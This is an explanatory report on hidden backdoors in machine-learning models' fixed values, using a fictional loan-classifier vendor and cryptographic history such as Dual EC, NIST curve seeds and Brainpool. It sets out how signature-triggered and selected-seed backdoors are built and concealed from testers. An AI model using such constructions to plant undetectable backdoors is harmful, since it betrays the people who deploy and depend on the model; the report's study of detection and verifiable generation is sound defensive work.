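# Hidden backdoors in the fixed values of AI systems, and how verifiable generation can rule them out

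## Background: the fixed values in an AI system and the ways they can be corrupted

Here, a fixed value is any number or group of numbers in an AI system that someone sets before deployment and that stays unchanged afterwards. Examples include the millions of weights in a neural network and the single cut-off score above which a bank grants a loan. Whoever sets a fixed value could hide a backdoor in it. A backdoor is a hidden property of the system that lets the holder of a secret change its behaviour at will.

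*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that wants a loan classifier. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and this one approves or refuses a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Building one takes heavy computing power and technical expertise, and Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* gives each as a reason to hire an outside firm. The bank hires a provider called Snoogle. When the model arrives, the bank tests it on applications it had withheld from Snoogle and finds it as accurate as promised.

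Snoogle has nevertheless built in a way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The model might refuse an applicant who asks for 20,000 but approve the same applicant for 20,013. Only Snoogle knows which change will work for each applicant, so it can sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people who would otherwise be refused loans.

The accuracy test misses this because it samples ordinary applications, which almost never carry the right alteration. If one in a billion carries it by accident, a test on 10,000 applications has about one chance in 100,000 of including such a case, and even then the bank would see at most one odd error. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) starts from the question of whether examining a model more closely would work better, and *Statistically Undetectable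 Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes up the same question for the many-layered networks that most current AI uses.

The doctored application resembles an adversarial example, which can also fool models that have no backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. A few black and white stickers on a road sign can make a classifier misread it, although a human driver still reads it correctly. Nobody has to plant such weaknesses, and anyone with the skill can look for them. Researchers have broken many of the proposed defences, and the more resilient ones reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation. Someone has to create a backdoor, however, and using it requires a key. The bank could not tell from one flipped loan decision alone whether it had met an adversarial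 example or a backdoor.

### Where the fixed values come from

Many fixed values start as random draws. A neural network computes its output by combining its inputs with weights, which need starting values before training can adjust them step by step. Engineers draw these values at random because if all the weights started equal, training would adjust them all alike and the network would learn little. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys the other places where machine learning depends on chance, including how data is split into training and test sets and which examples are used in each training step.

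Physical noise is too slow a source for this many random numbers, so the software uses a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed calculation that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A toy generator might take the latest number, multiply it by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, every time and on every machine. Real generators use much better recipes, but anyone who has the seed and the recipe can still compute the whole sequence. A seed of a few bytes is therefore enough to reproduce billions of initial weights.

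Deep networks adjust all of their random initial weights during training. Some simpler designs adjust only the last layer and leave the input layer as the generator produced it. The origin of this frozen random layer matters more because the layer stays unchanged in the finished product.

Watermark keys are also drawn at random. A common kind of watermark for AI-written text biases the model's choice of words according to a pseudorandom pattern. A secret key determines the pattern, and anyone who holds the key can later test a text for the watermark. According to *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026), researchers have documented attacks on training data, model weights and software dependencies, but have given comparatively little attention to the randomness that AI systems rely on.

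Other values come from judgement. The loan classifier probably computes a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the minimum score for approval. A threshold of 0.7 rejects more people who would have repaid than a threshold of 0.5 does, but it also approves fewer people who will default. The threshold can be calculated only after someone has decided how much worse one error is than the other.

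Finally, the trained weights are learned from data, because nobody knows beforehand what they should be. They depend on the examples, the training program, the seed, and dozens of settings that an engineer picked, so they inherit any faults in the drawn and chosen values used in training.

What it can mean to call a value honest depends on where the value came from. Calling a random draw honest means precisely that it came from a known distribution by a stated procedure and that nobody steered the result. People choose a threshold for reasons, good or bad, rather than drawing it from a distribution. Calling learned weights honest means at least that the stated procedure, run on the stated data, produced them. Even then, someone may have tampered with the data.

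### Planted, selected and leaked values

A fixed value can go wrong in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

A planted value is one that somebody built around a trapdoor instead of drawing or computing it as claimed. A trapdoor is a secret that makes a task easy for its holder and infeasible for everyone else. Snoogle might promise the bank a random input layer but deliver one built around a trapdoor, and it could do so without changing the data or the rest of the training program. NIST lists control over source code among an attacker's capabilities and gives the random number generator as an example of what the attacker might modify. It adds that such changes can introduce backdoors when a client outsources training to a more powerful party. Cryptographers know the problem from Dual EC, a backdoored random number generator that came into wide use.

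A selected value comes from a procedure whose every step is acceptable, but the cheater chooses among the results. Suppose that one honest seed in a thousand yields a model that favours customers of Snoogle's sister company. If Snoogle trains with 5,000 seeds and reports only the one it likes best, its chance of finding such a model is better than 99 per cent. The chosen seed contains no trapdoor, and inspecting it will not reveal the 4,999 that Snoogle discarded. Selection usually biases the result in the chooser's favour without giving the full control of a backdoor, but it requires no cryptography and leaves little evidence. Thresholds are also easy to select this way, since anyone can try a hundred cut-offs and then defend the most convenient one.

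A leaked value was generated honestly but is known to someone who should not know it. For example, an employee might copy a watermark key. Sometimes the value was never secret. Prabhu and colleagues found that Keras, a popular machine-learning library, sets its seed by default to the fixed text "global_seed", and that other software falls back on the computer's clock, which an outsider can often estimate. For many values, a leak is harmless. A published threshold still works, and researchers often publish their seeds so that others can repeat an experiment. A leak matters where the protection depends on secrecy, as with a watermark key or random noise that hides personal data.

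A single incident can fall into more than one category. For example, an attacker who replaces a system's seed has falsified the seed's origin and also knows every number generated from the new seed.

Checking a value's origin can address planting and selection. Suppose the bank requires Snoogle to compute the input layer from a seed with a published generator, and then repeats the computation. A layer built around a trapdoor would fail the comparison, because Snoogle would have no seed that reproduces it. Snoogle could still have tried thousands of seeds and selected one that suited it. To rule that out, the bank must also know that Snoogle had no choice of seed, perhaps because the bank supplied it. Neither precaution helps against a leak, because even a perfect record of how a value was generated doesn't show who has read it since. The remedies for a leak are to keep the value secret and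 to replace it if it gets out. Secrecy conflicts with public checking, because publishing a watermark key so that everyone could recompute it would make the key useless.

### Ideas borrowed from cryptography

The same few concepts from cryptography are used both to check where a value came from and to hide a backdoor.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* requires the output to have a fixed length, and it must be infeasible to find an input that produces a given output or to find two inputs with the same output. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. In NIST's *NSRL Test Data*, the output for "abc" begins BA7816BF, and the output for a million repetitions of "a" begins CDC76E5C and is the same length. Two people with copies of a huge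 weight file can therefore check whether the copies match by comparing 64 characters.

A commitment is a published string that binds its author to a value without revealing it until later. Suppose Snoogle must settle the approval threshold before it sees the bank's test results. It picks 0.62 and publishes a hash. If it hashed only "0.62", the bank could hash all hundred two-digit thresholds and see which one matches. Snoogle instead hashes the number together with a long random string, and later reveals both. The random string keeps the threshold hidden until then, and since Snoogle cannot find a second input with the same hash, it cannot change the threshold. A commitment proves that the value existed by a certain date, but it doesn't show how Snoogle chose 0.62, and Snoogle may have tried every alternative the previous week.

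A digital signature uses a pair of keys: a signing key, which the signer keeps secret, and a verification key, which the signer publishes. Snoogle could sign the finished model file, and the bank could check the signature with the verification key. If anyone had altered even one weight in transit, the check would fail. A valid signature would prove only that Snoogle issued the file, and the model could still contain a backdoor that Snoogle put there. Goldwasser and colleagues use the strict definition of security, under which a forger who has obtained valid signatures on many messages of their own choosing still cannot produce one for a new message. Valid signatures are easy to recognise but practically impossible to make without the signing key. This is useful to an honest publisher, and equally useful to someone who wants a backdoor that only one person can trigger.

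In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, are different. The friend holds the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who saw no difference could only guess, and would guess right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the friend that the balls differ, but don't reveal which one is red. In principle, a provider could similarly prove that it had computed a model's weights from a committed seed and dataset without revealing either.

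The last concept concerns the limits of inspection. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell a sample of one from a sample of the other. In the exact definition, the distributions come in families indexed by a size parameter n, and an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The algorithm receives a sample from one of the two distributions and outputs 1 or 0. For every efficient algorithm, the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 in the two cases must eventually stay below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

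A loaded die fails this standard badly. If it lands on six a quarter of the time, 600 rolls will show about 150 sixes, where a fair die would show about 100. A well-designed generator does much better. Suppose it expands a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. It can produce at most 2^256 different sequences, while a million fair coin flips can produce 2^1,000,000, so the two distributions are almost as far apart as possible, and nearly all coin-flip sequences are ones the generator can never output. Yet cryptographers believe that no feasible test can distinguish the best generators from coin flips, because the obvious method, trying every seed, would take far too long. If a planted input layer were related to an honest one in this way, the bank could inspect every weight and run any feasible test, and still do no better than guess which of the two Snoogle had delivered.

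## Trapdoored constants in cryptography and the search for constants above suspicion

For about fifty years, cryptographers have argued about where the constants in ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes come from. These constants could have taken almost any value, and whoever writes the standard chooses them for everyone who uses it. The random number generator Dual EC is the best-known case in which someone appears to have planted a constant with a backdoor.

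### The two points in Dual EC

Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, which here is the set of whole-number pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. A fixed rule adds any two points to give a third point on the same curve. Adding k copies of a point Q gives the point kQ. A computer can calculate kQ from k and Q in a few hundred steps, even if k has more than 70 digits, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to find k from Q and kQ.

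The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, its state. To produce output, it computes the point sQ and releases most of that point's x-coordinate. It then computes sP, whose x-coordinate becomes the new state. An outsider who has seen the output can't recover s, and so can't compute sP.

Someone who knows a number d with P = dQ can find the generator's next state without knowing s. They reconstruct the point R = sQ from the output and multiply it by d, which gives the next state because dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. They can then compute every later output until fresh randomness enters the generator.

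Powers of ordinary numbers behave the same way, and a small example can be checked by hand. If we keep only remainders after division by 23 and choose Q = 5 and d = 3, then P = 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. From state 7, the generator outputs 5⁷, which leaves 17, and moves to state 10⁷, which leaves 14. Anyone who knows d can cube the output 17 to get the same 14, then compute the next output, 5¹⁴, which leaves 13, before the generator releases it.

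The real generator uses a 256-bit curve and omits 16 bits of each x-coordinate from its output, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possible values for the missing bits. About half of these do not correspond to a point on the curve. Each of the rest gives a different prediction of the next output, so two more bytes are enough to eliminate nearly all of them. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed in 2007 that 32 bytes of output are enough for an attacker who knows d. Secure web connections can expose about that much, because the browser and server begin by sending each other unencrypted random numbers.

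On the curves in the standard, some number d satisfies P = dQ even if the points were chosen honestly. The backdoor is someone's knowledge of d. A cheat who picks d at random and multiplies Q by it gets a point P with exactly the same distribution as an honest random draw, so no test of P and Q can distinguish the two cases. Even an examiner with enough computing power to find d could not tell from it whether anyone already knew it.

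If the designers had produced Q by hashing a public string and converting the result to a point, they would have known no more about d than anyone else. But NIST published P and Q without explaining how Q was generated, which left open whether the designers knew d.

### From the standards committee to the Juniper firewalls

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, promoted Dual EC in an American standards committee in the early 2000s. Some members understood the danger, and two of them, from the company Certicom, filed a patent application in January 2005 that described the trapdoor and ways to disable it. The committee let implementers generate their own points, but a product could obtain the federal security certificate only with the original ones. For that reason, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used the original points even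 though they knew of the risk.

Cryptographers also found ordinary faults in Dual EC. It was slow, and in March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen built a predictor that guessed its output bits with an advantage of 0.0011, which is far too much for a generator whose output should look random. NIST nevertheless published it that June as one of four recommended generators. RSA Security had already made it the default in its BSAFE library in 2004. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly adopted a flawed generator.

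In September 2013 the New York Times reported that the NSA had written a backdoor into the standard, citing memos leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Within days NIST advised against using Dual EC, and in April 2014 it withdrew the algorithm from its draft guidance. The NSA's director of research later called the agency's failure to drop its support for Dual EC regrettable. Nobody has published d, and the case against the NSA rests on the memos, the reported payment and the design.

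Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls. The firewalls ran Dual EC with a point Q that Juniper had supplied itself. Juniper had said that a second generator scrambled the output before outsiders could see it, but a programming error caused the firewalls to skip that step. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q without having to change anything else in the algorithm. Anyone who knew the matching d could then watch two offices open an encrypted link, predict the firewall's secret numbers and read the traffic. The firewalls went on working normally for about three years. Juniper's first repair restored its old Q, but the company had never shown how it made that point, so letting users choose their own constants had only replaced one unexplained point with another.

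### Suspicious constants with ordinary explanations

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government published in 1975, had looked just as suspicious. Its core is eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. IBM designed the cipher in consultation with the NSA, and neither explained the 512 numbers in the tables. For fifteen years, critics wondered whether the tables hid a trapdoor. Then Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and studies how the results differ. DES resisted the attack well, and even small changes to the tables made the cipher weaker. Its designers had known of the attack while it was still secret and had built the tables to withstand it.

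In 1980 the missing explanation gave outsiders reason to doubt the tables, but they could not tell from it whether the tables were sound, since sabotaged tables would have come without an explanation too. The case also complicates the search for constants above suspicion, because tables filled from the digits of pi would have reassured everyone but would very probably have been easier to break.

Suspicion about another set of constants lasted until 2026. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves that now protect many of the internet's secure connections. For each curve the NSA had supplied a 160-bit number, called a seed, whose hash determines the coefficient b in the curve's equation. The NSA did not say where the seeds came from. According to one recollection, its mathematician Jerry Solinas had hashed a joke sentence along the lines of "Jerry deserves a raise", but he could never reproduce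 it, and he died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 for finding where the seeds came from, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the seeds to clock readings, not to the joke sentence. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model how the seeds arose, without giving it any hints, and had the answer in under half an hour. In four of the ten NIST seeds, every block of eight hexadecimal digits begins with a digit from 0 to 7, so its top bit is zero. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) puts the odds of such a pattern arising by chance at one in 5,810. The pattern would be expected from lrand48, a generator in the C standard library that returns 31-bit numbers in 32-bit slots.

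The model reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to the starting values. It recovered ten of these values, all clock readings between May 1997 and April 1998. For P-256, one of the most widely used of the curves, the NSA's program started on 16 August 1997 and kept its 1,842nd candidate.

Until then, the hash had been the only protection that outsiders could check. It prevents a designer from choosing a convenient b first and then finding a seed to match, but the designer can still try seeds until one produces a curve with a secret weakness. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) worked out how much computation such a search would take. They imagined an official who chooses the curve for everyone and knows of a weakness, unknown to the public, in some fraction of the curves that pass every published test.

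Bernstein and colleagues had no real secret weakness to look for, so they used a harmless stand-in. They required the coefficient b to begin with the digits BADA55EC, which happens about once in four billion draws. The curve also had to pass strict public security tests, which they estimate about one curve in 33,000 does. Using 41 graphics cards, each computing 170 million hashes a second, they found within seven hours a 256-bit curve that met both conditions, and its seed looks like any other random string.

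A curve found this way differs from the points in Dual EC because, as Valsorda points out, a weak seed is only an input to a hash function and contains no key. Anyone else who discovered the weakness could exploit it too. In this report's terms, the curve is a selected value, while Q in Dual EC was, by all appearances, a planted one.

### Constants from public sources

The obvious remedy is to take away the designer's freedom to pick a seed. A nothing-up-my-sleeve number is a constant taken from a simple public source to show that nobody chose it for a hidden purpose. The name comes from magicians who pull back their sleeves before a trick.

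MD5, a hash function that Ron Rivest published in 1992, uses 64 constants of this kind. The i-th is the whole-number part of 2³² × |sin(i)|, with i in radians, so the first is 3,614,090,360, which anyone can check with a good calculator. SHA-1, the hash function used to generate the NIST curves, takes four constants from √2, √3, √5 and √10, although the square roots of the first four primes would have ended with √7. Bernstein and colleagues observe that the public accepted all of these numbers without complaint.

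Brainpool, a German consortium, applied the idea to whole curves in 2005 because its members distrusted the NIST seeds. The procedure takes a string of bits from Euler's number, 2.71828…, hashes it to get the coefficients a and b of the curve y² = x³ + ax + b, and tests the result. If the curve fails, it adds one to the string and tries again until a curve passes. A similar search that starts from pi supplies the prime. The tests address the problem DES raised, that a number from a public source may be weak, but they can screen only for publicly known weaknesses.

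When Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's published procedure, it produced the published curves only at the largest size. A later Brainpool document gives slightly different steps that do produce them. When a value of b is unsuitable, the original procedure looks for a new a, while the later one keeps a and tries the next b. Bernstein and colleagues found no mention of the discrepancy in Brainpool's documents. It looks like a mistake rather than sabotage, but it suggests that for years hardly anyone had done the recomputation on which the scheme depends.

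### What free choice is worth

Recomputation would not have been enough anyway. Brainpool could have started from pi instead of Euler's number, or used another hash function, and it would have had an equally respectable story to tell. Suppose that a designer could defend any of N derivations in public, and that a secret weakness affects a fraction ε of the curves that pass the public tests. Each derivation ends in a hash, so each behaves like a fresh draw. One derivation avoids the weakness with probability 1 − ε, and all N avoid it with probability (1 − ε)^N. The designer therefore finds at least one weak curve with probability

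1 − (1 − ε)^N.

With N = 2²⁰, about a million derivations, and a weakness that affects one curve in 2²⁰, the probability of finding a weak curve is about 63 per cent. It is below 100 per cent because the draws sometimes produce several weak curves and sometimes none. A designer needs about 1/ε derivations for a better-than-even chance and about 3/ε for 95 per cent. If the only derivations were the 17 best-known mathematical constants, the probability of finding the same weakness would be less than one in 60,000. The same formula gives Snoogle's chance with its 5,000 seeds as 1 − 0.999^5000.

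Bernstein and colleagues count around 900,000 Brainpool-like procedures, or close to 2²⁰, by multiplying the options for a handful of small decisions. They allowed 17 constants, among them pi, √2, the golden ratio and cos(1), plus the reciprocals, which makes about 34 starting points. A designer can start reading the digits at roughly two defensible places, and the choice between rounding and truncating gives another factor of 1.5. The remaining options are ten hash functions, nine ways to attach a counter, six input lengths, two byte orders and eight ways to distribute the hashes between a and b. The designer can plausibly justify each decision, for example by citing "the maximum-security standard" for one hash function and compatibility with an older standard for another. The researchers report that people who see one procedure find it very hard to imagine the others.

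They then searched for procedures that put the digits BADA55 somewhere in a, as a stand-in for a weakness. The chance of this is about one in 2¹⁷, and several of the procedures produced the digits. One starts from cos(1), uses a current hash function and counts up from zero. It is simpler than Brainpool's own procedure and looks more natural. To answer the suspicion that they had chosen an amusing string after seeing the results, they published a second procedure, which starts from Euler's number and produces the same string. They therefore estimated that criteria like Brainpool's let an attacker target a one-in-a-million weakness.

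Bernstein and colleagues' estimate for a Microsoft proposal is one in a hundred thousand, though the evidence for it is weaker. In 2014 researchers at Microsoft dropped the hash and took the smallest coefficient that gives an acceptable curve. Bernstein and colleagues counted the choices this rule still left open: 4 security levels, 8 sizes of prime, 8 shapes of prime, 2 classes of prime, 2 meanings of "smallest", 24 combinations of curve type and group size, 3 versions of one security test, and two further yes-or-no decisions. Together these give 294,912 combinations.

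They only counted these combinations and did not search them for a stand-in weakness. Without a hash, the combinations are also less certain to behave like independent draws. Counting the choice of security level is questionable too, because users who need one level will not accept another. Excluding that choice reduces the count to 73,728 and the chance of finding a one-in-100,000 weakness from 95 to 52 per cent.

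### Ways to leave less choice

One reply to the objection, already present in the last calculation, is to remove decisions. If a committee reuses an existing prime, hash function and format, a designer has fewer places to hide a preference.

In a stricter version, users accept only the fastest curve that meets stated security requirements. A designer then can't justify a slower prime by its elegance or compatibility, and public benchmarks can expose a false claim of speed. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that this would leave fewer than 80 primes and 12 combinations of security requirements, or fewer than 960 curves. The table applies the formula to their three counts.

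| How the designer must justify the curve | Defensible choices | Chance of reaching a 1-in-100,000 weakness | Chance of reaching a 1-in-a-million weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of a natural constant (Brainpool) | about 2²⁰ | over 99.9% | 65% |
| Smallest coefficient (Microsoft) | 294,912 | 95% | 26% |
| Fastest curve | fewer than 960 | under 1% | under 0.1% |

Their leading example of a curve chosen for speed is Curve25519, which Bernstein designed, so he is not a neutral judge of this criterion. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on him, and implementations by 23 authors support the curve's speed records. Someone choosing a curve for speed could still manipulate the list of security requirements, and the authors knew of no proposal that leaves only one possible curve.

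Valsorda doubts that the effort is worthwhile. He thinks no choice is objectively best, and a clever person can build a rational case for many different ones. He also accepts an argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that concerns ε instead of N. They argue that even with full control of the seeds, the NSA would have needed a weakness common enough among curves to find by searching, and that somebody should have noticed such a common weakness in 25 years of public research. This argument is a good defence of the NIST curves, but it is much weaker for the seed of a trained model, where selection requires no mathematical secret.

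The argument came up again in June 2026 on a cryptography mailing list, when Christian Huitema raised the case of a standard whose constants come from hashing "a well known piece of text", and an attacker who tries thousands of texts until one works. Kjörling (2026), in *mathematical constants*, replied that this would not be difficult for someone who knew what pattern to look for. The attacker could download Project Gutenberg, a free online library, hash the opening sentences of each book in several ways and keep any result that fits the pattern. With 70,000 books, twenty possible lengths and ten hash functions, there would be 14 million candidates. The published rule would name only one book, one edition and one hash function, and anyone could verify that it produces the constants. If someone later found the weakness, the designer could plausibly call it bad luck.

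Leichter (2026), in *mathematical constants*, blamed the habit of giving every new algorithm its own constants. The earliest designers took theirs from very few sources, and if the values don't matter, everyone could keep using the same ones. He also suggested publishing the algorithm first and filling in its constants later from a public source of random bits, so that the designer would have to fix the rule for generating the constants before knowing their values.

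A derivation can therefore clear its author of suspicion only if anyone can recompute the constant from the stated source and the author had few alternatives when choosing it. The NIST seeds now meet the first condition much better than the second. Before October 2026, a seed could have been any of 2¹⁶⁰ values, and only the NSA's computing power limited how many it might have tried. Now anyone can regenerate the seeds from a clock reading. But the period from May 1997 to April 1998 contains about 30 million seconds, and each would have started a different run of the program.

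An official willing to try them all would have had about a 63 per cent chance of finding a weakness that affects one curve in 30 million. The program also skipped some usable candidates, and nobody has yet found out why. According to Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA*, Anthropic considers malicious selection implausible. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests on the absence of any known weakness of this kind, because recomputing a seed cannot show how many others the NSA tried.

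## What it means for a backdoor in a model to be undetectable

No test of the two points in Dual EC could reveal whether somebody knew the secret number linking them. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues published a definition that lets researchers prove the same kind of statement about an entire machine-learning model.

### The definition

The definition begins with an honest training algorithm called Train. Train draws labelled examples from a data distribution, such as past loan applications marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and outputs a classifier h that returns +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). Because Train makes random choices, two runs usually produce different classifiers. An attacker therefore has to imitate the distribution of classifiers that Train produces, not one particular classifier.

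The attacker uses a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Snoogle secretly runs Backdoor in place of Train, and gets a classifier h̃ together with a string called the backdoor key. Activate takes the key and an input x, say an application that h̃ refuses, and returns an altered input x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The alteration stays within a preset distance γ and flips the model's answer. For models that output a score instead of a yes or no, Activate also takes as input the score the attacker wants.

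The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the classifiers Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those Train produces. Cryptographers call an advantage negligible if it shrinks as fast as computational indistinguishability requires. The size parameter n now determines the length of the keys.

Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so if Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, and the inputs that set off the backdoor must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. The tester receives one classifier and must decide whether Train or Backdoor produced it. A bank that also had a clean copy of the same model could compare the files, but it would then have had little need for Snoogle.

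The definition also depends on Train. If Snoogle promised only "a good model" and never said how it would train one, the bank would have no honest distribution to compare the model with, and "undetectable" would have no definite meaning.

### What the tester may do

A black-box tester can choose inputs and see the model's answers, but nothing else. A white-box tester gets the complete description of the model, including every weight, and the training data. In both cases, the attacker controls the whole training process. Since a white-box tester can also run the model on any input, a backdoor that is white-box undetectable is black-box undetectable too. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a tester weaker than either, who sees only averages such as the model's overall error rate. The bank's accuracy test in the Snoogle example is of this kind.

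Testers also differ in computing power. Computational undetectability concerns only tests that run in a reasonable time. Statistical undetectability covers every test, however long it takes, and its measure is the total variation distance between the two distributions. For distributions with densities p and q, this distance is

½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx,

and it equals the largest advantage that any tester could have. A die that lands on six a quarter of the time, and on the other faces equally often, is at distance 1/12 from a fair die. A tester who sees a single roll and answers "loaded" only if it is a six has exactly that advantage.

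*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* gives a white-box construction of this kind for networks whose first layer is a frozen random matrix with m rows and n columns. The distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With 100 rows and a million columns, the distance is about 0.01, so even a tester with unlimited computing power would correctly guess whether a model is backdoored only about 50.5 per cent of the time.

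This guarantee is stronger than a computational one because it doesn't depend on the tester's speed, but it is weaker in that an advantage of √(m/n) shrinks too slowly to count as negligible. A simple test comes close to achieving that advantage by summing the squares of the matrix's entries, since the total tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored model. The test would tell a buyer almost nothing about one model, but a buyer with tens of thousands of independently made models from the same seller might notice the difference. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out a similar gap in one of the white-box constructions from 2022, where the tester's advantage tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

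### A signature check beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their black-box construction with a simpler version that uses no cryptography. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret string of n bits. For each group, the model checks whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even. If all n results match the secret string, the backdoor determines the output. Otherwise, the classifier answers as usual. A given input matches by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. One further number determines which answer the backdoor produces.

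The weakness of this version is that the secret string is part of the network. Anyone who reads it there, or works it out from enough altered inputs, can use the backdoor too. A digital signature solves this problem because the model needs only the public verification key. The construction splits the input into a main part w, one bit y for the desired answer, and a space σ that can hold a signature:

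h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key, which never leaves Snoogle. To get an application approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. For a signature of n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

The input therefore needs enough room for a signature. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, which take about 155 decimal digits to write, so Snoogle could not hide one in the last digits of a loan amount. It would need a much longer application form, or a model that takes images.

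If forging signatures is infeasible, no efficient tester can find the backdoor by using queries to distinguish h̃ from h. The two classifiers give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature, so a tester that could distinguish them would at some point have to submit an input that contains one. Anyone could then forge a signature by running the tester and checking each of its queries with the public verification key.

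Even a tester who has read the whole model can't find an input on which h̃ and h differ, because signatures remain secure when everybody knows the verification key. The method works for any classifier, and the attacker doesn't need the training data.

Someone reading the weights may still notice the signature check. Eggen and colleagues consider it easy to find, because the verification logic is explicit in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it. They showed that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep and might look fairly natural there, but they could not prove that this would conceal the check. A bank that found the check would know something was wrong and could remove it, but could not trigger the backdoor. According to Eggen and colleagues, a construction by Draguns and colleagues for language models has a similar limitation, in that no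 efficient attacker can find the trigger, even with all the weights, but the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable.

By contrast, a white-box undetectable model cannot contain a recognisable step that tests for the key. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* therefore uses a model with no branches, in which the ordinary calculation produces the flipped answer.

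### What a customer can learn from a doctored input

Snoogle's business would suffer if customers could resell its service. A customer who has bought ten doctored applications might try to work out how to make an eleventh. A backdoor is non-replicable if having such examples doesn't help anyone make new ones.

The formal definition of a non-replicable backdoor compares two attackers. Both have the model, but only the first may also ask for altered versions of as many inputs as it can handle. Each tries to produce two inputs that are close together but get different answers, and the first attacker may not reuse an altered input it received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker with access to altered inputs, some efficient attacker without that access succeeds as often, up to a negligible difference. The comparison is needed because many models have ordinary adversarial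 examples, which an outsider might find without help.

The signature construction meets this condition. An attacker who used the examples to produce a new signed input would have forged a signature, which is infeasible. If the attacker succeeds in some other way, they didn't need Snoogle's examples. Goldwasser and colleagues show this by replacing the model's verification key with one from a new key pair, so that anyone with the new signing key can supply all the examples without Snoogle.

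Backdoors that alter only the random draw lack this protection in their basic form. Their Activate algorithm adds the same key to every input, so a customer can recover the key by subtracting an original application from its activated version.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature version for image classifiers. They wrote a message and its signature into the lowest-order bits of an image's pixels, where the change is invisible to a viewer. A separate program extracted the signature, checked it, and replaced the classifier's answer if the signature was valid. The message included the image's true label so that the program could ensure its replacement was wrong.

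On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the clean model was right 92.26 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 0.80 per cent with valid signatures in the right place, but stayed at 92.29 per cent with the signatures in the wrong place. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, valid signatures cut accuracy from 80.11 to 1.03 per cent.

The signature check was slow enough that it could give the backdoor away. With Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, a signature takes up 2,420 bytes, too many for a CIFAR-10 image. On ImageNet, extracting the signature took up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary classification. A black-box tester in the formal definition sees only the model's answers, but a real customer can also measure how long they take, and the program has to look for a signature in every image.

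### Hiding the check by obfuscation

One could next scramble the program so that a reader can't find the check. Cryptographers call this obfuscation, and the form they have studied most is indistinguishability obfuscation. It takes a circuit (a program written as a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) and outputs another circuit that does the same thing. If two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, their obfuscated versions must be computationally indistinguishable.

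Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that this was enough. The guarantee applies only to circuits that agree on every input, while a clean classifier and a backdoored one disagree whenever the input contains a valid signature.

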